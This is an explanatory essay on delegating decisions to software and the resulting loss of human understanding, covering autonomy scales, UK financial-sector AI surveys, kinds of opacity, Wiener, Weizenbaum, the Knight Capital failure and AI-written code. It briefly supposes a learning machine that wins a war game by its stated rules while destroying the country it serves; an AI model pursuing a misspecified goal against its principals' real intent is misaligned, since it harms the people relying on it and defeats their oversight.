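# Delegating decisions to machines and the loss of human understanding: the critics' case and the evidence

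## Handing a decision to a machine, and what it takes to understand one

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision or a recommendation that a person then approves. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and courts in the United States to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Some of this software applies rules that a person wrote. Much of the newer software consists of learned models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on written rules.

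Since 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early warning on the subject, critics have argued that people who hand decisions to software lose the ability to explain those decisions, and can then no longer judge them, correct them or answer for them. The objection is not about accuracy, so it would stand even if a bank's software made fewer bad loans than the bank's staff once did.

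Delegation means giving a system a choice that a person or an office used to make and usually remains answerable for. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define it more broadly, as the allocation of a task together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. In practice, organizations often transfer only some of these. A bank that installs credit software, for example, lets the software choose but remains liable. Tomašev and colleagues also list features that affect how much oversight a task needs, including verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (whether someone can undo it). Credit decisions are hard to verify because a lender learns whether the people it accepted repay, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

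### From advice to action without review

Delegation comes in degrees. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats as the origin of all later ones. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gave a nine-step version for aviation. At the first step the computer offers no help. At the next three it lists alternatives, ranks them, or recommends one. At the fifth it carries out its recommendation only if a human approves, and at the sixth it does so unless a human vetoes it within a limited time. At the last three the computer acts and then informs the human, informs the human only on request, or ignores the human altogether.

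Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly define five levels for AI agents, software that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. Each level is named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer, who can only watch. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) adds a distinction between authority, which determines the decisions an agent may make, and autonomy, which is how independently it carries them out.

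On scales like these, the middle position, where a person approves the machine's recommendation, may be less safe than it looks. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist and a credit officer with a risk score. Each signs the final decision, but the software has already filtered the evidence, ordered the options and set the default, the answer that stands unless somebody changes it. When a deadline is close and disagreeing means extra work, deferring becomes routine. The article offers no measurements, but its illustrations fit a theory from economics. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs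 can acquire real authority while managers keep the signature, so the definition of automated decision-making has to include recommendations that a person approves.

### How far delegation had gone by 2026

British finance offers some of the more detailed figures on AI adoption. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of the sector, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, reports that 86% of firms had adopted AI. Adoption was 75% in the previous edition (Bank of England, 2024) and 58% in 2022.

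Firms have been much slower to give up review. According to a Chinese news report on the new survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 80% of firms have deployed AI agents and 2% give them high autonomy. Fewer than a tenth expected to let agents execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms in the survey rate as most important, according to Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms said they knew these outside systems in depth, according to 凤凰网, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. Financial Institutions News reported that two years earlier, 46% of respondents said they only partially understood the AI they used. A firm that only partly understands its AI may have a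 person approve the system's decisions and still employ nobody who can explain them.

According to OECD figures cited by the World Economic Forum, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years before. After dealing with more than 30 employers, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office concluded in March 2026 that most organisations did not recognise that they were making decisions by software alone. In the public sector, Canada has automated parts of its immigration officials' work since 2014, and agencies elsewhere use predictive software to look for benefit fraud and for children at risk.

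### Four things "understanding" can mean

When someone complains of not understanding a decision, the complaint may concern any of four abilities:

- knowing how the system works in general: what information it uses, how it combines it, and what its builders wanted it to achieve;
- knowing why it gave this output, which means knowing the rationale, the grounds of the particular decision, stated so that someone could agree or disagree with them;
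- being able to predict what it will do with a given case, including a slightly altered one;
- being able to dispute the grounds, by showing that a fact is wrong or that a consideration ought not to count.

A person can have one without the others. Regular commuters predict a traffic light well without knowing anything about its controller. A pharmacologist may know how a drug works but not why it failed in one patient.

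On the second ability, the philosopher Vincent Müller points out in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025) that people who ask "why?" after a bank refuses them a credit card want a justification in terms of reasons, not only a causal story. A complete log of every multiplication inside the bank's computer would be a causal account, but it would give the customer no reasons to dispute. Müller adds that nobody expects total transparency from people or machines. How much justification we demand depends on the stakes, and we demand the most in law and where safety is at risk.

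### A lender's scorecard

Suppose a lender scores each applicant from two facts, the number of missed payments and the debt ratio (the percentage of income that goes on repaying debt):

score = 600 − 40 × (missed payments) − 1 × (percentage points of debt ratio above 30)

The lender accepts anyone who scores 550 or more. An applicant with one missed payment and a debt ratio of 45% scores 600 − 40 − 15 = 545, so the lender refuses the application.

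If the lender publishes the scorecard, this applicant has all four kinds of understanding. The formula is the general account of the system, and the rationale is the 40 points lost for the missed payment and the 15 lost for the debt ratio. The applicant can predict with simple arithmetic that a debt ratio of 40% would have given a score of exactly 550, and a clean payment record 585. The applicant can also dispute the refusal by showing that the payment did arrive on time, or by asking why one missed payment should lower the score as much as 40 percentage points of debt ratio. The reason isn't in the scorecard, but somebody chose the number 40, and the applicant can ask that person to explain it.

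Suppose the lender now replaces the scorecard with a learned model, which developers fit to the records of several hundred thousand old loans. The model takes in 300 facts about each applicant, combines them using 100,000 fitted numbers, and produces an estimated probability of default. The lender refuses anyone above 8%, and our applicant's estimate is 9%.

The scorecard always subtracts one point for each point of debt ratio above 30. In the model, the effect of the debt ratio can depend on the other 299 facts about the applicant, so the same ratio can count heavily against one person and hardly at all against another. No single line in the model gives that effect, as one does in the scorecard. How much understanding this removes depends on who wants to understand the decision.

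| | Applicant | Loan officer | Model's builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works in general | Lost, unless the lender publishes a description | Lost, unless the lender provides training | Kept in outline: the data, the target, the fitting procedure, the error rates |
| Why this output | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Prediction | Lost | Kept only by running the model | Kept only by running the model |
| Disputing the grounds | Can correct facts, without knowing which ones mattered | The same | Can challenge the overall pattern of errors, but not the ground of this refusal |

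The lender can still predict the model's decisions better than one might expect, because anyone there with access can enter 40% and see the result. But they can no longer know the result without trying it, and the results may not follow an orderly pattern. The model might accept this applicant at 40% and refuse at 38%. Developers can also compute explanations for a single output, but these may not identify the real grounds for it.

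The builders' column matters because some lawyers think people exaggerate the problem of technical opacity. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a firm can disclose a lot about even the most inscrutable model, including the characteristics of its training data, its main design choices and how its errors are distributed across social groups. They are right about the first row of the table, and such disclosures also give outsiders grounds for disputing the model as a policy. But they don't tell an applicant why the model refused them.

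### Kinds of opacity

Opacity is always relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who cannot find out its rationale. In a widely used definition that Müller quotes, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge.

The best-known classification comes from Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 separated three kinds of opacity by their cause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the gap between people who write code and people who do not, and the opacity that machine learning itself produces at scale. The last comes from a mismatch between the mathematics of a fitted model and the way people reason. Burrell separated them because each calls for a different remedy. If the lender hides its two-line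 scorecard, ordering it to publish the scorecard would solve the problem. If it publishes the model's code to an applicant who cannot read code, the applicant needs training or an expert's help. Neither remedy works for the third kind, because an expert could read all 100,000 of the model's numbers and still not find a stated reason for the refusal.

Firms defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let applicants game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that firms may be protecting themselves from scrutiny, and they define gaming narrowly, as behaviour that wins people outcomes they do not merit. By that definition, an applicant who pays off debt until the ratio really is 40% is not gaming the system.

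Müller distinguishes kinds of opacity by who lacks understanding and whether they could gain it. Shallow opacity affects only the users and the people being decided about. The institution could find out the reasons but chooses not to disclose them, as with a hidden scorecard. In standard or "black box" opacity, experts do not know the reasons either, and could not learn them through further research. In deep opacity, nobody could possibly know, whatever effort they made. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern data. No analyst can guarantee what a future method, or a combination with another dataset, will extract from the applicant's records. Deep opacity therefore undermines the consent the applicant gave when handing over the data more than it undermines the explanation of the refusal.

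Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. When a model is opaque in practice, a competent engineer may fail to understand it simply because it has too many parts, or because its developers retrain it every few weeks and each review is out of date before it ends. Wood and Rebera hold that large language models are opaque in both ways. They use "in principle" loosely, though, since they include systems whose underlying mathematics nobody has worked out yet but later research might.

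They also show how opacity and autonomy make each other worse. Suppose an opaque system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who reviews the footage sees no weapon and takes no action. The guard can catch the mistake without knowing why the system made it, because the guard has independent evidence and time to look at it. If the same system is built into a weapon that selects and engages its own targets, there may be no chance for anyone to catch the mistake.

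### The critics' argument, premise by premise

No single critic has set the whole argument out in this form, but its parts fit together as follows.

1. Software works too fast, and grows too large, for the people responsible to follow what it does.
2. Experts cannot state all of their judgement as rules. An expert system (a program, typical of the 1970s and 1980s, that applies if-then rules collected from human experts) therefore lacks part of the grounds on which the experts themselves decide.
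3. A learned model contains no stated rationale. Neither an after-the-fact explanation, computed separately from the process that produced the decision, nor a reasoning trace, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, reliably supplies one.
4. What a model's builders do understand fails to reach the executives who choose to rely on it.
5. Supervisors, the people assigned to check, approve or override a system's decisions, lose the skill and attention the job requires. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and overlook evidence against it.
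6. Without the rationale nobody can properly judge or correct a decision, however good the system's record.
7. People who cannot judge or correct a decision cannot answer for it.

The critics conclude that delegation leaves responsible people unable to judge, correct or answer for what happens in their name.

Premises 1 to 5 describe separate ways to lose understanding, and the critics need only one of them to hold in a given case. Refuting the claim about rules, for example, does not answer their objection to a bank that uses a learned model. The argument is more vulnerable at premises 6 and 7, because every version depends on them. If a tested record of reliability can substitute for a rationale, opacity does less harm than the critics suppose, whatever caused it. The argument also cannot be against automation as such, because the published scorecard automates the decision completely and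 everyone can still understand it.

The critics' case also does not depend on human decisions being transparent. The United Nations University's *Rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* concedes that institutions run by people have always been opaque. It bases its case on redress, arguing that a persistent person can challenge a flawed human judgement and get it overturned, whereas ordinary appeals are largely out of reach when a biased system makes millions of decisions a day. Volume alone cannot be the reason, because if a published scorecard decided a million applications a day, every refused applicant could still check how their score was added up, though somebody would have to hear the appeals.

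## Wiener and Weizenbaum on systems too fast and too large to follow

The critics' first premise combines two complaints, that systems are too fast to follow and that they are too large. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the complaint about speed. Twelve years later Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist also at MIT, made the complaint about size and quoted Wiener in support. A system can have one fault without the other. An old payroll program that runs once a month may still be too big for anyone to follow, and a ten-line program can do damage before its author notices.

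### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He also rejected the conclusion drawn from it, that the makers could always step in and change what the machine did.

Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build eventually. But understanding it could take longer than the machine takes to act, and might even take generations. Machines work far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, even when they are no more intelligent. A machine may therefore finish its task long before anyone knows how it did it, and by then criticism is too late to matter. Wiener compared this to driving a car, which may already have hit the wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

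The argument can be written as an inequality. People control a machine only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Complexity matters here only because it lengthens the second term. That term is zero for anyone who understood the machine before switching it on, which limits the argument in a way Wiener did not discuss. Speed prevents understanding only when people have to work out what a system is doing while it runs. The lender's published scorecard, for example, stays understandable at any speed.

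Being able to stop the machine is not enough either. Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action, in which people do something, observe the result and correct themselves. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder. The patient's muscles may be sound, but they send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, an operator who lacks timely information cannot use a working off switch effectively.

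Wiener's example from business was a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had no news of the market and had also given the machine the wrong goal. Wiener concluded from such cases that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He applied this to nuclear war, where a learning machine would have to train on war games because no one has experience of a real nuclear war to give it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules and still destroy the country.

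### The checkers program and Samuel's refutation

Wiener's evidence that machines can outperform their makers was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that the program learned in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did.

The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum:

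score = piece advantage + w₁ × feature₁ + … + w₁₆ × feature₁₆

The features were properties of the board such as control of the centre. Samuel supplied 38 of them, and the program used 16 at a time and had to find the weights itself. After each move it compared the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. A higher score from looking ahead was evidence that the features counted in the position's favour should have more weight and those counted against it less. The program also played against a copy of itself that kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted the new weights when they proved better.

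Wiener thought this showed that people who make learning machines do not have complete control over them. They might not foresee the machine's moves or the weighting behind those moves. He concluded that with this kind of programming, designers no longer effectively understand many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and has no will (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he wrote, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. The version in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* includes Wiener's name: "Wiener, to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in." Samuel never changed his mind, and in comments drafted for a mathematician in Pittsburgh, he called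 Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and the fears "largely unjustified" (Samuel, 1981).

Samuel was right about the program's goal. He fixed the piece-advantage term himself, and he notes in his paper that reversing its sign would have made the program play to lose its pieces, and get better and better at it. He was also right that every weight followed from his instructions. But Wiener's claim was about what the programmer knows, and a person can write instructions without knowing everything that follows from them, just as nobody knows all the theorems that follow from the axioms of geometry. Samuel described the correct weights, and even their signs, as unknown when the learning began, so he could not have put them in himself. In the first test series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at one time or another, and two of them returned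 to the top of the list with their signs reversed.

The program is nonetheless a poor example of a machine that its maker cannot understand. It periodically printed its twelve leading features, which Samuel could interpret. From these records he worked out that an opponent's bad play often misled the program, and that it ranked new features at the top on too little evidence. He corrected both faults. Wiener conceded in a 1964 interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the machine beat its inventor only "until he learned a little more about checkers".

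The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says that Samuel's program was never as strong as its reputation, and in 1965 the world champion won all four of his games against it by mail.

Wiener's point about time does hold for this program. It usually spent about 30 seconds on a move and took about 7.5 milliseconds to score a position, so it could score at most 4,000 positions per move. A person who spent one minute checking each score would need up to 67 hours to review a single move. This delay does no harm in checkers, because the game can be paused during the review.

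Wiener, then, had the stronger argument about learning machines, and it has become stronger since. The lender's model has 100,000 fitted numbers without definitions, whereas each of Samuel's 16 weights belonged to a feature that a person had defined.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about blame than their quarrel suggests. Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Wiener said that if machines ever got the upper hand, it would be suicide and not assassination. He had told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness, and that people used computers intelligently in about one case in ten.

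### Programs with a theory and programs without one

In the 1950s Weizenbaum helped develop a system that processed cheques for the Bank of America, and in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) argued that a very large program is understandable only if it rests on a theory.

Weizenbaum gave two examples. Dendral was a chemistry program that applied the theory of mass spectrometry, a way of identifying molecules by breaking them up and weighing the fragments. Mathlab did applied mathematics. Weizenbaum argued that, unless the program contains an error, anyone who believes one of Mathlab's results is wrong must be disagreeing with a specific mathematical theory.

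For example, suppose a mathematics program gives the integral of x cos x as x sin x + cos x. A student can confirm the answer by differentiating it, which gives sin x + x cos x − sin x, or x cos x. If the program had returned x sin x − cos x, the same check would have given x cos x + 2 sin x and exposed the mistake. The student needs to know calculus to do this but doesn't need to see the program's code.

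Weizenbaum contrasted such programs with those that managers, governments and armed forces relied on. He called the latter enormous patchworks of programming techniques that rest on no theory anyone could state, and gave as examples the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon. Teams of programmers built these systems over many years. By the time a system came into use, most of the original programmers had left or moved to other work, and no person or small group could still understand its inner workings. Weizenbaum wrote that Wiener had foretold this, although Wiener had described a slightly different problem, a machine that acts faster than people can think. Users would be unable to understand Weizenbaum's systems even if they ran slowly.

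Weizenbaum concluded that organizations make decisions by rules and criteria that nobody knows explicitly. He also concluded that these rules can no longer change, because a programmer who alters something substantial without understanding the whole system will probably stop it from working. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers. Nobody liked them, but too many people depended on them for anyone to replace them. He also claimed that responsibility disappears in such conditions, since there is no author with whom a person could disagree.

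His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, includes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's description of how a program becomes a patchwork. As programmers add fixes that they only partly understand, they lose track of the details until they can no longer predict what the program will do and can only hope. When several people patch the same program and each tests it on their own examples, it may become more effective without any of them being able to explain why. Minsky's account improves on the 1972 article in one respect, because it explains how a team can lose its understanding of a program even when nobody has left.

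Weizenbaum also changed his argument in the book, now holding that some tasks, such as judging a court case or a patient's state of mind, should not be given to computers at all. *The Limits of Computation*, a study of Weizenbaum and ELIZA, quotes his reason, which was that computers might reach correct decisions in such cases, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection would apply even to a program whose every rule was public, so it needs a separate defence that explains what is wrong with those bases.

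Weizenbaum's 1972 argument has weaknesses too. A program can be understandable because it is small, even without a theory behind it. The lender's scorecard rests on no theory of why people default, yet anyone can follow it. Weizenbaum also gave no details of the military systems, so readers had to take his description on trust.

The claim that large systems become immune to change was too strong as a general law. Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one knows all of it. Yet its developers release a major new version every two or three months, typically with about 13,000 sets of changes, according to their documentation. They can do this because they divide the code into parts with their own maintainers, record who changed what, and test heavily. Weizenbaum described what happens to organizations that do none of these things, and many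 such organizations still exist.

### Incomprehensible to whom, and for what

Ronni Rosenberg examined the idea more closely in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised. Rosenberg argued that incomprehensibility, like opacity, depends on the person, but also on what that person uses the system for and the standard by which they judge it. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who try to modify it.

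In her example, the users understand the system and the experts do not, the reverse of the usual picture. The clerks have less to understand because they need to know only what the system will do with a booking, while the analysts need to know what else will happen if they alter a line of code. She wrote that a person may understand a system well enough to rely on it in normal use but not well enough to risk changing it. One of Weizenbaum's two consequences can therefore occur without the other, since an organization can know exactly what criteria its software applies and still be afraid to change them.

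She found this gap even in the programs that Weizenbaum admired. Users could understand MACSYMA, a large system for solving calculus problems, because they could check its answers against a settled mathematical theory. But the theory shows only that an answer is wrong, not where the fault lies in the code, which may be largely incomprehensible. If programmers cannot find the fault, or if repair would cost too much, users can either abandon the system or adapt to its quirks. According to Rosenberg, they too often adapt because they depend on the system too much to return to older methods.

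Users could in principle check the output by hand, but they rarely have the time. Rosenberg cites John Kemeny, then president of Dartmouth College, who thought simple economics ruled out having a well-paid employee spend a week on what a computer does in minutes. Wiener's problem of time scales therefore arises even in office work, where there is no emergency. The employee could catch an error, but no one will pay for the check until the error has done harm.

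By 1980 computer scientists were offering technical remedies. Verification means proving that a program does what its specification requires. Structured programming means building a program from small blocks with clear entrances and exits, so that a reader can follow it from top to bottom. Rosenberg judged that these methods mostly address only the program. A disorderly design process may still produce orderly code, and the larger system includes the people who chose the problem, supply the data and act on the results. Even a computer-checked proof that the lender's software subtracts 40 points for each missed payment would not explain why the lender chose 40.

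She illustrated the point with a system Bank of America built in the late 1960s. The designers found that the bank had no complete set of rules for its work. Staff handled unusual transactions informally and often case by case, which let them consider a client's circumstances. The computer needed rules, so the bank had to create them, and personal decisions became less common. Even perfect code would not have helped a client understand why the bank had stopped making exceptions.

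Rosenberg was right about the limits of these remedies, but her definition of a system makes the conclusion almost unavoidable. If the system includes everyone who designs, runs and depends on it, no method that works on code could make it comprehensible, and the same would be true of a hospital or a tax office with no computers. Her narrower point is more useful, that one has to say what a person needs to do with a system before asking whether that person understands it.

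### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote the best-known attack on Weizenbaum's book. In his 1976 review, *An Unreasonable Book*, he called it "moralistic and incoherent". He complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later qualified them with contradictory ones, which made his position hard for a critic to pin down. McCarthy was more worried by Weizenbaum's argument that some research is obscene and should not take place. He warned that such vague moral objections would give officials a pretext for suppressing whatever they disliked.

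Weizenbaum and McCarthy also disagreed about whether judges know anything that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum reported that McCarthy had asked this question expecting the answer "nothing", and took that answer as a sign of how far the field had gone wrong. McCarthy stood by the question but added that we might only *eventually* be able to tell a computer what judges know. He thought his position was strongest for knowledge that one person can reliably teach another.

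McCarthy's reply has some force against the 1976 book. If judges can teach the grounds of their decisions, programmers may be able to write those grounds down, and a program that contained them would be easier to inspect than a judge. But the reply defends what computer science might achieve, so it does not answer the complaint about patchworks. An organization whose program contains thirty years of repairs is not helped by the fact that a program could in principle contain explicit grounds, and Weizenbaum's 1972 article was about systems the Pentagon had already bought.

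### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an October 2013 order.

The fault began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the market until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the software, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop, and they did not retest the function.

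In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring anyone to.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market and made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own.

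Staff could have stopped the system at any time, but did not know what was wrong with it. The system had sent 97 internal emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", starting about an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. After trading began, the engineers guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

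This matches Wiener's ataxia almost exactly. Knight could trade but did not know its own position, and its attempt to correct itself made things worse. Weizenbaum's account fits how the fault arose, since the change in 2005 broke a part of the system that nobody was thinking about. But people could understand Knight's software. Investigators later traced the failure step by step, and any engineer who had looked at the eighth server the evening before could have prevented it. The understanding came too late, which supports Wiener more than Weizenbaum.

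The case also shows how an organization can stay in control without understanding everything. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have cut off the orders within minutes, whether or not anyone remembered Power Peg. With such a limit, the time people need to understand the fault drops out of the inequality. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. But a limit works only against dangers that somebody can state in advance as a number, and nobody could do that for a lender's model that refuses the wrong people at a normal rate.

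### Code that no person wrote

In 1972 the people who understood a program left before it came into use, and by 2026 a program could come into use without any person having written it. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports figures from a securities filing by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line, and each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If an engineer spent the same time reading as before, a piece of code that once got an hour would now get 80 seconds. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind's AI also wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

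Whether the reviewers understand what they approve is harder to establish. Some of the more careful evidence comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on large projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, which indicates that they were judging the code. They also took 19% longer with AI while believing that it had made them about 20% faster. So people who knew their software well could still assess what a model added to it, but their impressions of how the work was going were unreliable, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask programmers how well they are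 coping.

The surveys are still not reassuring. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, questioned more than 1,100 developers for its *State of Code* survey, published in January 2026. About 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar profits from such worries, but that alone would not easily explain the gap between the two figures. The programmers knew of the risk and seem to have made Kemeny's calculation that checking takes more time and effort than they can spare.

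In February 2026, Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software engineering at the University of Victoria, described a team of her students who had built a product quickly and, after seven or eight weeks, could not make simple changes without breaking something else. The students first blamed messy code. The deeper problem was that none of them could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together. One student team proves little about professional engineers. But within two months, with the whole team still present, both of Weizenbaum's consequences had appeared, criteria that nobody knows and a system that nobody can safely change. In an experiment at Anthropic, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar tool also did worse than others on a quiz about it minutes later.

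AI can also shorten the time that understanding takes. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code, compared with 37% who used it every day to build new features. More than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. A tool that could read all eight of Knight's servers and report the forgotten function within a minute might have saved the firm several hundred million dollars. Its engineers would still have had to decide whether to believe the tool while the firm was losing $10 million a minute.

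## The Dreyfus brothers on expert judgement that cannot be stated as rules

McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, brothers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave what amounts to an answer. Hubert was a philosopher who had criticised artificial intelligence research since the 1960s. Stuart worked in operations research, which uses mathematical models to plan the work of businesses and armed forces. They held that experienced people mostly decide by recognising a situation, without applying rules to it. If they are right, judges cannot fully state the grounds of their decisions to a computer or to anyone else.

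### From rules to recognition

The brothers developed their theory while studying how pilots learn to fly. *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) set it out for the US Air Force. Their 1986 essay *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, which they later revised, illustrated the five stages with driving and chess. The brothers argued that people begin with abstract rules and move gradually to particular cases, whereas traditional theories hold that people begin with particular cases and gradually abstract rules from them.

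Novices follow rules based on features that anyone can recognise without experience. For example, a student driver changes into second gear when the speedometer shows ten miles an hour. A chess novice learns a value for each type of piece and makes any exchange in which they gain more value than they lose.

Advanced beginners also use features that they have learned to recognise from examples but cannot define. The driver changes up a gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing, and can tell a drunk driver from an impatient one. The chess player notices a weakened king's side and follows the maxim to attack it.

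Competent performers notice more than they can handle, so they choose a plan and ignore whatever does not bear on it. A driver leaving a motorway considers the speed, the road surface and the time available, concludes that the car is going too fast, and decides whether to brake. A chess player who has decided to attack the enemy king disregards the weaknesses this creates in her own position. Because competent performers choose the plan themselves, they feel responsible for the result, and the brothers thought this involvement necessary for further progress. In their view, a driver who reacts to a near miss only by adopting a stricter rule for overtaking will never get beyond competence.

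Proficient performers see their goal without choosing a plan, but they still have to work out how to achieve it. On a wet bend, the driver feels that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. The chess master sees that she should attack, then calculates how best to do it.

Experts see what to achieve and how to achieve it at the same time. An expert driver slows down without noticing, perhaps in the middle of a conversation. A chess grandmaster looks at the board and a move comes to mind. By one estimate, a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position.

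Stuart Dreyfus tested whether strong chess players can manage without much conscious calculation. He had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games. The addition should have left him little capacity for working out moves, so the result supports the claim. But the brothers describe a single player and give no scores, and the experiment cannot show whether Kaplan's brain was applying rules unconsciously.

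Stuart Dreyfus (1981), in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, admitted that no argument in principle excludes the possibility that experts follow rules unconsciously, and he did not expect neuroscience to settle the matter in his lifetime. But he concluded that even if experts do follow such rules, they cannot pass them on to a programmer because they cannot bring them to mind.

He also cited an experiment in which psychologists told 24 people that a sealed letter must carry a 5d stamp, and asked which of four envelopes they needed to turn over to catch violations. Twenty-two correctly chose the sealed envelope and the one with a 4d stamp. When the psychologists posed the same logical problem with arbitrary symbols, only seven of the 24 solved it. Familiarity had helped most of these people solve a problem that they could not solve in the abstract.

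### Rules that experts no longer use

The builders of expert systems interviewed specialists, wrote down their facts and rules of thumb, and programmed these into a computer. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of this work, believed that experts had learned their rules so thoroughly that they no longer noticed them, as most people no longer notice how they tie their shoes. But when he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert tended to reply that it was true, but that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it was not. At that point, he complained, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

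Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that expertise consists of just such thousands of special cases. They compared Feigenbaum to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro how to recognise piety and got only examples. Feigenbaum assumed that experts still follow rules they have forgotten. The brothers thought that experts no longer use the rules they learned in training, but recall them when questioned. A program built from those rules can apply them faster than any beginner and retain every fact, but it will be competent at best.

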